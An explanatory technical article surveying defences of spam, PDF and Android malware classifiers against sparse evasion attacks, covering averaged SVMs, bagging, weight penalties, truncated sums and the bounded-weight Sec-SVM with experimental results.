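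The table also shows two drawbacks of spreading weight. A legitimate email that mentions a pharmacy gets the same score as the disguised spam, so both robust filters would block it, while the ordinary SVM would not. Averaging also lowers the score of spam that contains only "pills" from 1 to 0.

Averaging also depends on chance. With only five filters, there is a 1 in 16 chance that they all draw the same word, which leaves the averaged weights as uneven as a single filter's. With 20, the chance is about 1 in 500,000.

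A theoretical result in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (Ma and Sun, 2026) supports part of this reasoning. The paper defines feature instability as the average squared change in a prediction when one feature is removed and the model is retrained. It proves, for linear regression and for methods such as random forests, that averaging over random feature subsets can reduce this instability, and that smaller subsets reduce it more. But retraining lets the model rely more on the remaining features, whereas a spammer changes the message after training. In the two-word example, an ordinary SVM retrained without "pills" moves that word's weight to "pharmacy" and still gives spam with both words a score of 1. The SVM is therefore perfectly stable on that message by Ma and Sun's measure, even though misspelling one word is enough to evade it.

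Kolcz and Teo also proposed reweighting the features, which takes at most twice as much computation as standard training. Rescaling a feature affects training because of the regulariser. If a feature's value is halved, the SVM needs twice the weight to get the same contribution from it, and the squared penalty on that weight is four times as large. Shrinking the strongest features therefore tends to shift weight onto the others.

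To compare how evenly weights were spread, Kolcz and Teo calculated the share of the total absolute weight held by the k heaviest features, for every k. This share is k/d if all d weights are equal, and is already 1 at k = 1 if one feature has all the weight.

### Bagging and random subspaces

Biggio, Fumera and Roli recognised Kolcz and Teo's averaging as the random subspace method, which researchers had already used to make classifiers more accurate. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010), they asked whether it also makes classifiers more robust, and whether bagging does the same. In bagging, every filter sees all the features but trains on its own random sample of the messages, drawn with replacement. Words that look decisive in the full training set may look less so in some samples, which could lower their average weight. The averaged SVM that Demontis and colleagues later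 tested on Android apps combines bagging with the random subspace method.

In fuller experiments published the same year, the three researchers used the TREC 2007 collection of 75,419 emails received between April and July 2007. They trained SVM and logistic regression filters on 20,000 messages and tested them on the next 20,000, with 20,000 words as features. They also averaged groups of 5, 10 or 20 filters. For random subspaces, they trained each filter in a group on 30%, 50% or 80% of the features. For bagging, they trained each on a sample 30%, 50% or 100% as large as the training set. They repeated each experiment five times.

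They also tried to set the weights of SpamAssassin, whose features are the results of several hundred tests rather than single words. They left out the tests that never fired on this mail, which left 549. Nine of these come from SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier and are far more informative than the rest. SpamAssassin's developers adjust the default weights by hand because they don't trust learned weights to be robust, so the defaults served as another baseline.

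The simulated attacker could add or remove any feature, up to a fixed number of changes. In the white-box version, the attacker followed the greedy order described earlier, so the filter would catch at least as much spam under any other attack with the same number of changes. The researchers also tested an attacker with a partly scrambled ranking of the features and one with a random ranking. Even the one with the random ranking knew which words were good and which were bad.

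The table shows the SVM results for averages of 20 filters, each trained on 30% of the features or messages. The detection rate is an average over false positive rates from 0 to 10%. Evenness summarises Kolcz and Teo's shares as a number from 0 (one feature has all the weight) to 1 (equal weights). It differs from the ratio E. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an evenness of 0.5 but an E of 0.33.

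| Features | Weights | Detection rate on unmodified mail | Evenness | Robustness to the white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Single SVM | 99.3% | 0.233 | Baseline |
| Words | Random subspaces | 99.2% | 0.251 | No improvement |
| Words | Bagging | 99.7% | 0.274 | Better |
| SpamAssassin tests | Single SVM | 98.3% | 0.147 | Baseline |
| SpamAssassin tests | Random subspaces | 96.8% | 0.434 | Better |
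| SpamAssassin tests | Bagging | 98.4% | 0.143 | About the same |
| SpamAssassin tests | Hand-tuned defaults | 97.4% | 0.601 | Much better |

When the features were words, bagging made both SVM and logistic regression filters more robust at every setting and slightly improved detection of unmodified mail. Random subspaces helped logistic regression a little, except when there were only five filters. They never made the SVM more robust, including at settings where they spread its weights slightly more evenly. The gains in evenness were small.

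On SpamAssassin's tests the ranking reversed, with random subspaces ahead of bagging, and Biggio and his colleagues attributed this to the nine strong tests. Under bagging, every filter uses all nine and gives them most of the weight. A random subset of 30% of the tests contains fewer than three of the nine on average, so many of the filters have to learn from weaker tests. This makes the averaged weights much more even. Against attackers who made many changes, random subspaces were as robust as the hand-tuned weights and sometimes more so.

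The more robust filters also missed more unmodified spam. With 20 filters trained on 30% of the tests, the share that the SVM missed rose from 1.7% to 3.2%, and with ten filters it rose to 4.8%. Larger subsets raised this share less but also evened out the weights less. With 20 filters trained on 80% of the tests, the SVM missed 1.8%, but evenness was only 0.207. With the hand-tuned weights, the share was 2.6%, so by this measure they were both more accurate and more even than the average of 20 filters trained on 30% of the tests.

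The attacker's knowledge mattered more than the averaging method. With logistic regression on words, a white-box attacker needed fewer than 20 changes to lower the detection rate to 80%, whether the filter was single or averaged. The attacker with the partly scrambled ranking needed more than 60 changes, and the one with the random ranking needed more than 400. The hand-tuned SpamAssassin weights lost their advantage against these less informed attackers. A single SVM or logistic regression filter was about as robust when the ranking was partly scrambled, and more robust when it was random. This fits the earlier point that spreading weights evenly makes knowing them less useful to an attacker but need not weaken an average attack.

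### Evidence from other tests

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) used the same TREC 2007 collection that researchers used to compare penalties on the weights. The filters used 1,000 words as features and were trained on 1,000 emails. Only two of the methods tested were more secure than a standard SVM. One was InvarSVM, which, like Globerson and Roweis's method, trains against harmful changes to each message. The other models the filter and the attacker as players who choose their moves at random. Both learned more uniform weights than the standard SVM, so the attacker had to change more words to lower the score significantly.

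Whether averaging works on other kinds of data depends on how redundant the features are. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (2019) compared subspace classifiers, which are trained on subsets of the features, with random forests on five public datasets while an adversary corrupted a limited number of features. In one case, the subspace classifiers tolerated roughly twice as many corrupted features before making many errors. On census data, they were less accurate than the random forest when nothing was corrupted, but more accurate than it as soon as corruption began. According to the paper, such methods won't suit every problem. If only one feature carries the necessary information, classifiers trained without it have no substitute for it.

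## Which penalty on the weights resists sparse evasion best?

Averaging many filters evens out the weights indirectly, but a defender can also train a single detector with a regulariser that favours even weights. In their study of sparsity, which first appeared in 2016, Demontis and colleagues compared five SVMs that differ only in this penalty. The SVM that penalises the largest absolute weight held up best against sparse evasion, both on spam and on malicious PDF files. But it uses nearly every feature, which makes the detector larger and harder to interpret, so they also proposed a compromise called the octagonal penalty.

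### Five penalties and the weights they favour

All five SVMs minimise a penalty on the weights plus C times the total hinge loss. An invented example shows how the penalties differ. Suppose three keywords have feature values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in a malicious PDF, and together they must add exactly 2 to the score, so that w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.1w₃ = 2. The table gives the weights that minimise each penalty under this constraint, with λ = 0.5 for the elastic net and ρ = 0.7 for the octagonal penalty.

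| SVM | Penalty | Cheapest weights | Largest weight | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ½‖w‖₂² | 1.59, 0.79, 0.16 | 1.59 | 1.78 |
| Infinity-norm | ‖w‖∞ | 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.17 |
| 1-norm | ‖w‖₁ | 2, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Elastic net | (1 − λ)‖w‖₁ + (λ/2)‖w‖₂² | 1.80, 0.40, 0 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Octagonal | (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞ | 1.33, 1.33, 0 | 1.33 | 1.89 |

The standard SVM weights each keyword in proportion to how much it helps and rarely sets a weight to exactly zero. Under the infinity-norm penalty, raising a weight that is below the largest one doesn't increase the penalty, so even the weakest keyword's weight rises to that maximum. The 1-norm penalty increases by the same amount for each unit of weight, whichever keyword receives it, so all the weight goes to the keyword that helps most per unit. The elastic net gives the weakest keyword zero weight but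 leaves the weights of the other two very uneven.

The octagonal penalty also drops the weakest keyword, but it gives the other two equal weights. The number of keywords with nonzero weight depends on ρ. In the example, one keyword has all the weight if ρ is below 0.5, two share it if ρ is between 0.5 and about 0.93, and all three share it above that. With two features, the pairs of weights that have the same penalty form an octagon, which gives the penalty its name. Four of the octagon's corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero, and the other four lie where the two weights are equal in size. With more features, some features share a single absolute weight at each corner and the rest have zero weight. Training tends to end at or near these corners because the penalty and the hinge loss are both piecewise linear.

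### The tests on spam and PDF files

For the spam test, Demontis and colleagues also used the TREC 2007 collection. They built a dictionary from the first 5,000 emails and kept the 200 words that best separated spam from legitimate email. Each word was a yes-or-no feature. The simulated spammer could add or remove any of the words, and each change counted equally.

The PDF collection held about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious files. The features were counts of 114 keywords, each standing for an action such as opening another document stored inside the file. The attacker could only raise the counts. Because a count, unlike a yes-or-no feature, can be raised repeatedly, the best attack is to insert the same keyword many times.

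In both tests, the researchers drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples at random, trained on half and attacked the malicious samples in the other half. They repeated this five times. For each number of changes, up to 40 for spam and 80 for PDF files, they measured the area under the ROC curve (detection rate plotted against false positive rate) for false positive rates up to 10%.

*Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Demontis, 2018), a doctoral thesis, covers the same experiments and gives the share of weights that were zero and the evenness E. The heaviest feature's share of the total absolute weight is 1/(dE), calculated here from the rounded E.

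| SVM | Spam: zero weights | Spam: E | Spam: heaviest word's share | PDF: zero weights | PDF: E | PDF: heaviest keyword's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 37% | 1.4% | 0% | 47% | 1.9% |
| Infinity-norm | 4% | 96% | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| 1-norm | 86% | 4% | 13% | 91% | 2% | 44% |
| Elastic net | 67% | 6% | 8% | 55% | 13% | 7% |
| Octagonal | 12% | 88% | 0.6% | 69% | 29% | 3% |

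The infinity-norm SVM's performance fell most slowly as the number of changes grew, and Demontis describes its advantage over the standard SVM as potentially drastic. The octagonal SVM traded only a little of this security for more zero weights, and on PDF files it was more secure than the standard SVM.

The table also shows how closely the learned weights matched the patterns in the example. E cannot exceed the share of features in use, and it reaches that limit only if all their weights are equal in size. On spam, the infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs both reached it, so apart from the words they dropped, these filters just counted good and bad words. On PDF files, the octagonal SVM came close, with an E of 29% against a limit of 31%.

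The number of zero weights also depends partly on tuning. Demontis and colleagues chose C, λ and ρ by cross-validation on the training data to maximise the area under the curve plus αE plus βS, where S is the share of zero weights. They set both α and β to 0.1 for the PDF files and raised α to 0.2 for spam to favour security, which probably explains part of the difference between the octagonal SVM's 12% zeros on spam and 69% on PDF files. The tests used only 500 training samples per run, and the attacks edited feature values without producing real emails or files.

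Demontis reports that penalising errors on malware more than errors on benign samples brought only a slight further improvement in security. A defender can do this by giving the two classes different values of C, which amounts to training against larger changes to malicious samples than to benign ones. This fits real attackers better than the equal treatment of both classes in the theorem of Xu and colleagues.

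### Why sparse detectors are easier to evade

Weights of zero are useful because the detector doesn't have to store or look for those features. Demontis and colleagues had phones and embedded devices in mind, where memory and processing time are limited. A short list of weights is also easier for an analyst to read. On the PDF files, the 1-norm SVM used only about 10 of the 114 keywords.

If only m features have nonzero weights, the heaviest must hold at least 1/m of the total weight. With ten keywords, that minimum is 10%. The 1-norm SVM was far above it, at roughly 44%, because its few weights were also very uneven. The octagonal SVM used about 35 keywords, and its heaviest held about 3%, close to the minimum of 2.9%, so its nonzero weights were nearly equal. The elastic net used more keywords, about 51, but its heaviest still held about 7%.

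The octagonal SVM is also the PDF detector mentioned earlier that was more secure than the standard SVM despite its lower E (29% against 47%). Its many zeros can't fully explain this, because its heaviest keyword also held a larger share of the total. A plausible explanation is that E also counts positive weights, which an attacker who can only add keywords can't exploit. A direct test would compare the two detectors' most negative weights relative to their scores on malware, but the thesis doesn't report those weights. Demontis considers the problem minor because E still worked for tuning the trade-off on these files.

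### Dense attacks reverse the order

In a dense attack, the attacker changes many features slightly, within a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. The matching penalty is the Euclidean length of the weights. The last two columns of the invented example show how this changes the ranking. The infinity-norm SVM, which resists sparse attacks best because its largest weight is smaller than any other classifier's, is the worst against dense attacks because its weights have the greatest Euclidean length.

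Demontis and colleagues illustrated this with a handwritten 9 that an attacker alters until the detector takes it for an 8. The image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 255. The sparse attack could change the values by 2,000 in total, enough to switch about eight pixels between black and white. The dense attack could change the image by a Euclidean distance of 250, or about nine units per pixel if spread evenly. A negative score means the attack succeeded.

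| SVM | Score after the sparse attack | Score after the dense attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Infinity-norm | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| 1-norm | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| Elastic net | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 0.032 | −0.11 |

The infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs withstood only the sparse attack, and the standard and elastic-net SVMs withstood only the dense one. The 1-norm SVM failed against both. These results come from one image. Each detector's score has its own scale, so the signs of the scores are more informative than their sizes. Dense changes are harder to see, so an attacker who wants an image to look untouched has a reason to prefer them. On spam and PDF files, Demontis and colleagues tested only sparse attacks.

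### Dropping the extreme terms instead

A cap on the weights limits the damage from one change only if the feature's value is also bounded. If an attacker can set a feature to any value, a single change defeats every linear detector that uses that feature, however small the weight. *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies this attacker, who may change any K features by any amount. Its defence leaves the weights uncapped. It discards the K largest and the K smallest contributions wᵢxᵢ and adds up the rest.

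Suppose K is 1 and a malicious sample has contributions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.4. The ordinary sum is 2.1, and the truncated sum, without 0.9 and −0.4, is 1.6. If the attacker changes the first feature so that it contributes −1,000, the ordinary sum drops to −998.8. The truncated sum, now without −1,000 and 0.7, is 0.5, so the detector still flags the sample.

An attacker who can change K contributions does the most harm by replacing the K largest with extremely negative ones. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) proves the equivalent result for a trimmed sum of distances. Truncation then discards the K altered terms and the K largest that remain, leaving the original sum without its 2K largest terms. Delgosha and colleagues proved a looser bound that covers changes in both directions, in which the truncated sum after the attack differs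 from the original ordinary sum by at most 8K times the largest absolute contribution. A few very large contributions therefore weaken this defence too.

For that reason their full method, FilTrun, first removes features that do more harm than good under attack. In one of their examples, a single feature is more informative than all the others. With a million features, a detector that keeps this feature can withstand about 100 changes, compared with about 1,000 for one that ignores it, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors.

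FilTrun is provably optimal in the limit of very many features, meaning that no classifier has a lower error against the worst K changes. The proof assumes that malicious and benign samples are equally common, that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread and opposite averages, that the features are independent within each class, and that the defender knows these distributions. If all d features are equally informative, then, apart from logarithmic factors, the attacker has no effect in the limit when K is well below √d, and no classifier does better than guessing when K is well above it. *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the result for K well below √d to a wider family of distributions.

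Even with a million features, though, the error bound that Delgosha and colleagues proved for FilTrun is far from this limit. In the equally informative case, the best possible error without an attacker is 16%. With 10,000 features, the bound exceeds 50% when the attacker changes a single feature, so it guarantees nothing. With a million features, it stays below 50% for up to five changes, although √d is 1,000. FilTrun may do much better than its bound, but experiments are needed to show that.

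Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, simplified the method and tested it on images. They proved, under the same kind of assumptions, that choosing the weights to minimise the truncated detector's error under attack makes the separate filtering step unnecessary, because a fragile feature can get a weight of zero. They then put truncated sums with K = 10 into the first layer of a neural network and trained it on attacked images of handwritten digits. The network classified 93% of the images correctly when an attacker with 5,000 queries could change three pixels, and 59% when the attacker could change eight. An ordinary network with the same training classified none correctly in either case. On unaltered digits, the truncated network's accuracy was 98.7% and the ordinary network's was 98.0%.

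Much of the truncated network's advantage on digits came from letting the attacker choose extreme values. In a second test, where altered pixels could go up to 100 times beyond the normal range, the median attack had to change 1 pixel to fool the ordinary network and 17 to fool the truncated one. When altered pixels had to stay within the normal range, the numbers were 13 and 21. On the CIFAR collection of small photographs, however, the advantage was about as large with the limit (3 against 17) as without it (2 against 11).

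Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the assumption about the distribution of the data. They proved that a truncated linear detector trained on the worst possible changes to its training samples approaches the best truncated linear detector as the training set grows. The result holds only if training finds those worst changes exactly, and it doesn't establish how good the best truncated detector is. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to d times K, which is large for a detector with many thousands of features.

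For yes-or-no features, truncation and even weights give partly the same protection. If malware has ten suspicious features of weight 0.25, two benign features of weight −0.25 and a constant of zero, its score is 2.0. Adding three more benign features lowers it to 1.25. A truncated sum with K = 3 discards three suspicious and three benign features after the attack, also leaving 1.25. Truncation helps when the weights are uneven. If the malware has only the ten suspicious features and the attacker adds one benign feature of weight −3, the ordinary score falls from 2.5 to −0.5, but a truncated sum with K = 1 discards the added feature and one suspicious feature, leaving 2.25. Truncation would also discard the heavily weighted feature in a harmless app, where it might be the best evidence that the app is benign.

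## How does the bounded-weight Sec-SVM learn from Android apps?

The infinity-norm SVM resisted sparse evasion best on spam and PDF files, but its penalty treats all features alike. In Android apps, attackers can change some features much more easily than others. Demontis and colleagues therefore kept Drebin's ordinary SVM objective for their Android detector and added a lower and an upper limit on every weight.

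### Drebin's objective with limits

Sec-SVM looks for the w and b that minimise

½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

subject to lⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every feature j

where lⱼ and uⱼ are the limits, which the defender fixes before training. The constant b has no limits, because an attacker can't change it.

If every feature has the same cap, a penalty on the largest absolute weight can replace it, since for every penalty strength some cap gives the same weights. But a cap lets the defender set the k in the bound f(x)/k before training, while with a penalty the defender learns the size of the largest weight only afterward.

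Another reason Demontis and colleagues preferred limits is that different feature sets may need different ones, depending on how attackers can manipulate the features. For example, network addresses are easy to add to an app, so a defender could keep their weights from falling far below zero. In their experiments, though, Demontis and colleagues used one upper and one lower limit for all features. They suggest that future versions could allow larger weights for features that are harder to manipulate, but warn that such features may be very difficult to identify and that treating all features equally may be better in practice.

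The training problem stays convex when the weights are bounded. Both terms of the objective are convex, and so is the box of allowed weights, because any average of two sets of weights within the limits is also within them. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

### One training step

Sec-SVM learns by stochastic gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps, each based on a random sample of the training apps. It starts with a random constant and random weights within the limits, and then repeats these steps:

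1. Draw a sample of apps and calculate a subgradient, which estimates the slope of the objective for each weight and for the constant. For weight j, the slope is wⱼ − C Σ yᵢxᵢⱼ, and for the constant it is −C Σ yᵢ. Both sums include only the sampled apps that have a hinge loss above zero.
2. Multiply each weight's slope by the step size and subtract the result from the weight.
3. Clip the weights: set any weight above its upper limit to that limit, and any weight below its lower limit to that one.
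4. Update the constant in the same way as the weights, but without clipping.
5. Recalculate the objective, and stop if it has changed by less than a small tolerance.

Clipping moves the weights to the nearest point within their limits. Each limit applies to only one weight, so clipping takes one or two comparisons per feature.

An invented example with three features shows one update. The limits are −0.1 and 0.5, C is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the constant is −0.3. The sample contains three apps:

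- a malicious app with the SMS permission and the device-ID call, which scores 0.35
- a malicious app with only the SMS permission, which scores 0.15
- a benign app with the device-ID call and the touchscreen feature, which scores −0.18

All three have a hinge loss above zero.

| Feature | Old weight | Slope | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send SMS messages | 0.45 | 0.45 − 2 = −1.55 | 0.605 | 0.5 |
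| Call that reads the device ID | 0.20 | 0.20 − 1 + 1 = 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Touchscreen hardware | −0.08 | −0.08 + 1 = 0.92 | −0.172 | −0.1 |

The constant has a slope of −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so it rises to −0.2. For these three apps, the update lowers the objective from 2.44 to 2.25.

The SMS permission's weight is now at its limit, but the first malicious app scores only 0.48 and still has a loss. In later steps, this loss can't raise that weight any further, but it keeps raising the weights of the app's other features, so the limits spread the weight across more features. The second malicious app has no other features, so only a higher constant can raise its score, and that would raise the scores of all benign apps too.

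The step size has to shrink during training for the weights to settle. Demontis and colleagues trained on 30,000 apps at a time. With their settings, the step sizes they tried initially ranged from about 0.03 to 0.20, and this range halved every 100 steps. Their formula for the slope doesn't scale the sampled losses up to the full training set, so with a small sample the hinge loss has less influence than it would with the full set at the same C. Biggio and Melis avoid this in *CClassifierSecSVM*, their code for the machine-learning library SecML, by using all the training apps in every step. Their version also starts with all weights at zero and lets the defender apply the limits to selected features only.

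### Why tight limits push weights to the edge

When training has found the best solution, each weight satisfies a simple rule:

wⱼ = C × (Mⱼ − Bⱼ), clipped to the limits

Mⱼ is the number of malicious training apps that contain feature j and still have a hinge loss, and Bⱼ is the same count for benign apps. Apps that score exactly 1 or −1 on the correct side can count as a fraction of an app. With C = 1, a difference of one app between the counts would give a weight of 1 or −1, so limits of 0.5 and −0.5 would hold the weight at one of the limits. A weight stays between the limits only if the two counts, including any fractions, are nearly equal.

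This explains why, as Demontis and colleagues observed, tighter limits tend to produce dense solutions in which the weights equal the upper or lower limit. In the earlier example with "pills" and "pharmacy", limits of −1 and 1 give both words a weight of 1 and leave the constant at −1, as averaging one-word filters did.

In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a Sec-SVM trained with equal upper and lower limits on its weights. For one FakeInstaller app, the ten most influential features each accounted for 3.39% to 3.51% of the total influence on the score, compared with 3.49% to 10.35% in a nonlinear SVM.

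To save computation, Demontis and colleagues kept only 10,000 of the apps' more than one million features, choosing those whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps. This did not significantly affect Drebin's accuracy. Of the features kept, 3,010 came from the manifest and 6,990 from the code.

### Choosing the limits

To balance accuracy against security, Demontis and colleagues chose the pair of limits that maximised

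A + λS

where A is the detection rate at 1% false positives without an attack, and S is the average detection rate under simulated attack. To calculate S, they ran a white-box attack that could both add and remove features, allowed it one change, then two, and so on up to a maximum, and averaged the results.

They used five-fold cross-validation on the training data to compare nine pairs of weight limits, combining upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1. They fixed C at 1 because in preliminary tests it made little difference unless it was very high, which caused overfitting.

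They set λ to 0.01 to avoid giving up too much detection of ordinary malware. Suppose one pair of limits detects 95.0% of malware without an attack and an average of 20% under attack, and another detects 94.7% and 60%. Their totals are 95.2 and 95.3, so the second pair is chosen. If the second pair detected only 94.5% without an attack, the first would be chosen, even though the second catches three times as much malware under attack. Since λS can never exceed one percentage point, the chosen limits detect at most one point less ordinary malware than the best pair on the grid. The rule therefore uses security mainly to decide between pairs that detect ordinary malware about equally well.

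This procedure produced the tighter limit for benign features. Demontis and colleagues don't list the chosen values, but the largest absolute weight averaged 0.5, which on their grid suggests limits of 0.5 for suspicious features and −0.1 for benign ones. With those limits, removing one suspicious feature weighted at the upper limit lowers the score as much as adding five benign features weighted at the lower limit.

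Against Sec-SVM, white-box attackers therefore gained more from removing features, whereas their most frequent changes against Drebin's SVM were mainly additions. This should help the defender, because features are harder to remove than to add without breaking the app. But the selection procedure was not designed to produce this advantage, since the simulated attack counted each addition or removal as one change.

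Demontis and colleagues also write that Sec-SVM gave almost all features the same absolute weight. That can be only roughly true if the limits differ in size. Among the features that attackers changed most often, a call that reads the name of the phone's network operator had the largest weight, at 0.04% of the total absolute weight. If its weight was 0.5, the total was about 1,250, and the average absolute weight of the 10,000 features was about 0.125. Most weights must then have been well below the upper limit.

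### A detector that uses only the manifest

Demontis and colleagues also trained a variant of Sec-SVM on only manifest features, which their simulated attacker could not remove. They wanted to see whether this detector would be more secure, since malware that has to keep its suspicious features can't imitate benign apps as closely.

The variant also used 10,000 features, distributed very differently:

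| Feature set | Full Sec-SVM | Manifest-only variant |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | 13 | 21 |
| Requested permissions | 152 | 243 |
| App components | 2,542 | 8,904 |
| Filtered intents | 303 | 832 |
| All code features | 6,990 | 0 |

Almost 90% of the variant's features are names of app components, which weakens the rationale because renaming a component removes the old feature. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can rename some components, although they would have to change the matching names in the code and leave the app's entry points unchanged. The variant also can't use evidence from the code, such as a call that sends text messages, and it detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

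### Why each dataset needs its own limits

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) built a later version of Sec-SVM using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They set a single cap k, so every weight had to lie between −k and k. They implemented the detector as a single-layer neural network, which computes the same kind of score, and clipped the weights at each training step. They started with k equal to the largest weight and lowered it until the weights were distributed much like those in the 2017 study, accepting a loss of at most 2% in AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The main text gives the final k as 0.25, but the appendix gives 0.2.

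| Study | Limits tried | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues | Upper 0.1, 0.5, 1; lower −0.1, −0.5, −1 | Highest detection plus 0.01 times average detection under attack | Larger limit for suspicious features; largest weight 0.5 on average |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | One cap, lowered step by step | Weights distributed as in 2017, with at most 2% loss in AUC | 0.25 (0.2 in the appendix) |
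| Melis and colleagues | One cap of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 | Highest detection at 1% false positives; stronger regularisation if results are within 1% | Typically 0.25 |

Limiting the loss in AUC is only a loose safeguard on detection, because AUC covers all false positive rates, including many that no operator would accept. In tests by Pierazzi and colleagues, the ordinary SVM flagged 5,330 of 5,952 unmodified malicious apps (90%), while Sec-SVM flagged only 4,108 (69%). The cap on weights may not explain the whole difference, since the two detectors may have had different false positive rates. Pierazzi and colleagues also attribute part of Sec-SVM's lower performance to the method they used to train it, which converged less well than the one they used for the ordinary SVM.

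A cap that works on one dataset may be too tight or too loose on another. Under a low cap, malware needs many suspicious features to get a high score, and apps from another period, or a different selection of features, may not provide enough of them. A cap of 0.25 changes nothing if an ordinary SVM's largest absolute weight on the dataset is 0.2. The size of the uncapped weights depends on C as well as on the data, so the defender has to tune the cap and C together.

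Melis and colleagues typically arrived at a weight cap of 0.25 and a C of 1 on both of their datasets, one with apps from 2010 to 2012 and the other with apps from 2014 to 2016. However, they tried only three caps, so the best cap could still differ considerably between the two datasets.

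## How many more changes did Sec-SVM force on the attacker?

In the 2017 tests of Sec-SVM, a white-box attacker had to change fifteen features to bring its detection rate down to 60%, compared with two for Drebin's ordinary SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio is 7.5. Sec-SVM caught only slightly less unmodified malware than the ordinary SVM.

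### The apps and the detectors

Demontis and colleagues used the apps from the original Drebin study, 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious. They labelled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners. They counted an app as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half of them and kept the other half for simulated attackers who needed their own data. The remaining 66,944 apps formed the test set. About 64,000 of these were benign, so a false positive rate of 1% meant about 640 false alarms.

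The splits were random, so the training and test apps came from the same period. The results don't measure how well the detectors would handle malware that appears after training.

The tests compared Drebin's SVM, the averaged SVM, Sec-SVM and a Sec-SVM variant that uses only the manifest. All four used C = 1 and 10,000 selected features. The averaged SVM combined 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the features.

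Without an attack, the averaged SVM detected the most malware, more than 96% at a 1% false positive rate. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. Averaging therefore did not reduce detection here. Similarly, bagging had slightly improved detection in the spam tests that used words as features.

### Two changes against fifteen

The white-box attack made changes in the greedy order and stopped at a fixed number. Demontis and colleagues then measured how much of the altered malware each detector still caught at a 1% false positive rate. Sec-SVM's detection rate fell much more slowly than those of the ordinary and averaged SVMs.

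The ratio of 7.5 is coarse because it is calculated from small whole numbers. If the ordinary SVM had reached 60% after one change, the ratio would have been 15, and after three changes it would have been 5. The ratio also describes only one point on the curves, and it could be different at a detection rate of 80% or 30%.

Demontis and colleagues explain the result by the size of the largest weights, which is about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Based on these weights alone, evading Sec-SVM should take about five times as many changes. This estimate assumes that malware scores equally far above the threshold in both detectors and that each change lowers the score by as much as the largest weight.

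Dividing each weight by the detector's total weight removes the effect of scale. The heaviest of the frequently changed features held 0.25% of the total in the ordinary SVM, 0.19% in the averaged SVM, and only 0.04% in Sec-SVM, about a sixth of the ordinary SVM's share. Averaging seems to have shrunk most of the weights along with the largest, and shrinking every weight equally does not make evasion harder.

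These are changes to a list of features. *DroidBreaker* points out that early attacks of this kind altered feature values without producing the corresponding apps, so the count of fifteen does not measure how much work an attacker would have to do on a real app.

### Which features the attacker changed

The attacks on the three detectors relied on different features. The table gives the share of malware in which the white-box attack changed each feature, averaged over all possible limits on the number of changes.

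| Feature | Malware that has it | Changed against the SVM | Changed against the averaged SVM | Changed against Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call that reads the displayed text of an SMS | 2.4% | 90% | 4% | Under 0.03% |
| Permission to use account credentials | 0.05% | 66% | 68% | Under 0.03% |
| Touchscreen hardware | 0.6% | 64% | 42% | Under 0.03% |
| Call that reads the phone's network operator | 46% | 36% | 43% | 40% |
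| Call that requests a system service | 93% | Under 4% | Under 0.2% | 11% |

The first three changes add features that almost no malware had. An attacker who found one good addition against the ordinary SVM could therefore reuse it in nearly any malicious app.

The credentials permission also shows how such a weakness arises. A training set contained about 1,300 malicious apps, so a feature found in 0.05% of malware would appear in fewer than one of them on average. The SVM treated the permission as strong evidence that an app was benign because malware authors hadn't happened to request it, although nothing prevented them from doing so.

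The last two changes remove a feature, so the attacker can make them only in apps that have it. Against Sec-SVM, the most frequent change was removing the network-operator call, which fewer than half of the malicious apps contained. The attacker therefore had to adapt the attack to each app more than against the ordinary SVM.

### Attackers who don't know the weights

The surrogate attacker trained a detector on the 30,000 apps set aside earlier, so it had as much data as the defender and from the same source. Sec-SVM's advantage over the other detectors was clearest against this attack and the white-box attack.

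Demontis and colleagues nevertheless concede that Sec-SVM may not perform well enough against either attack. They suggest retraining the detector frequently and collecting more varied training data, so that attackers can't learn enough about it. But spreading the weight evenly makes exact knowledge of the weights less useful, so an attacker who knows only which features count as benign could still make progress against a retrained Sec-SVM.

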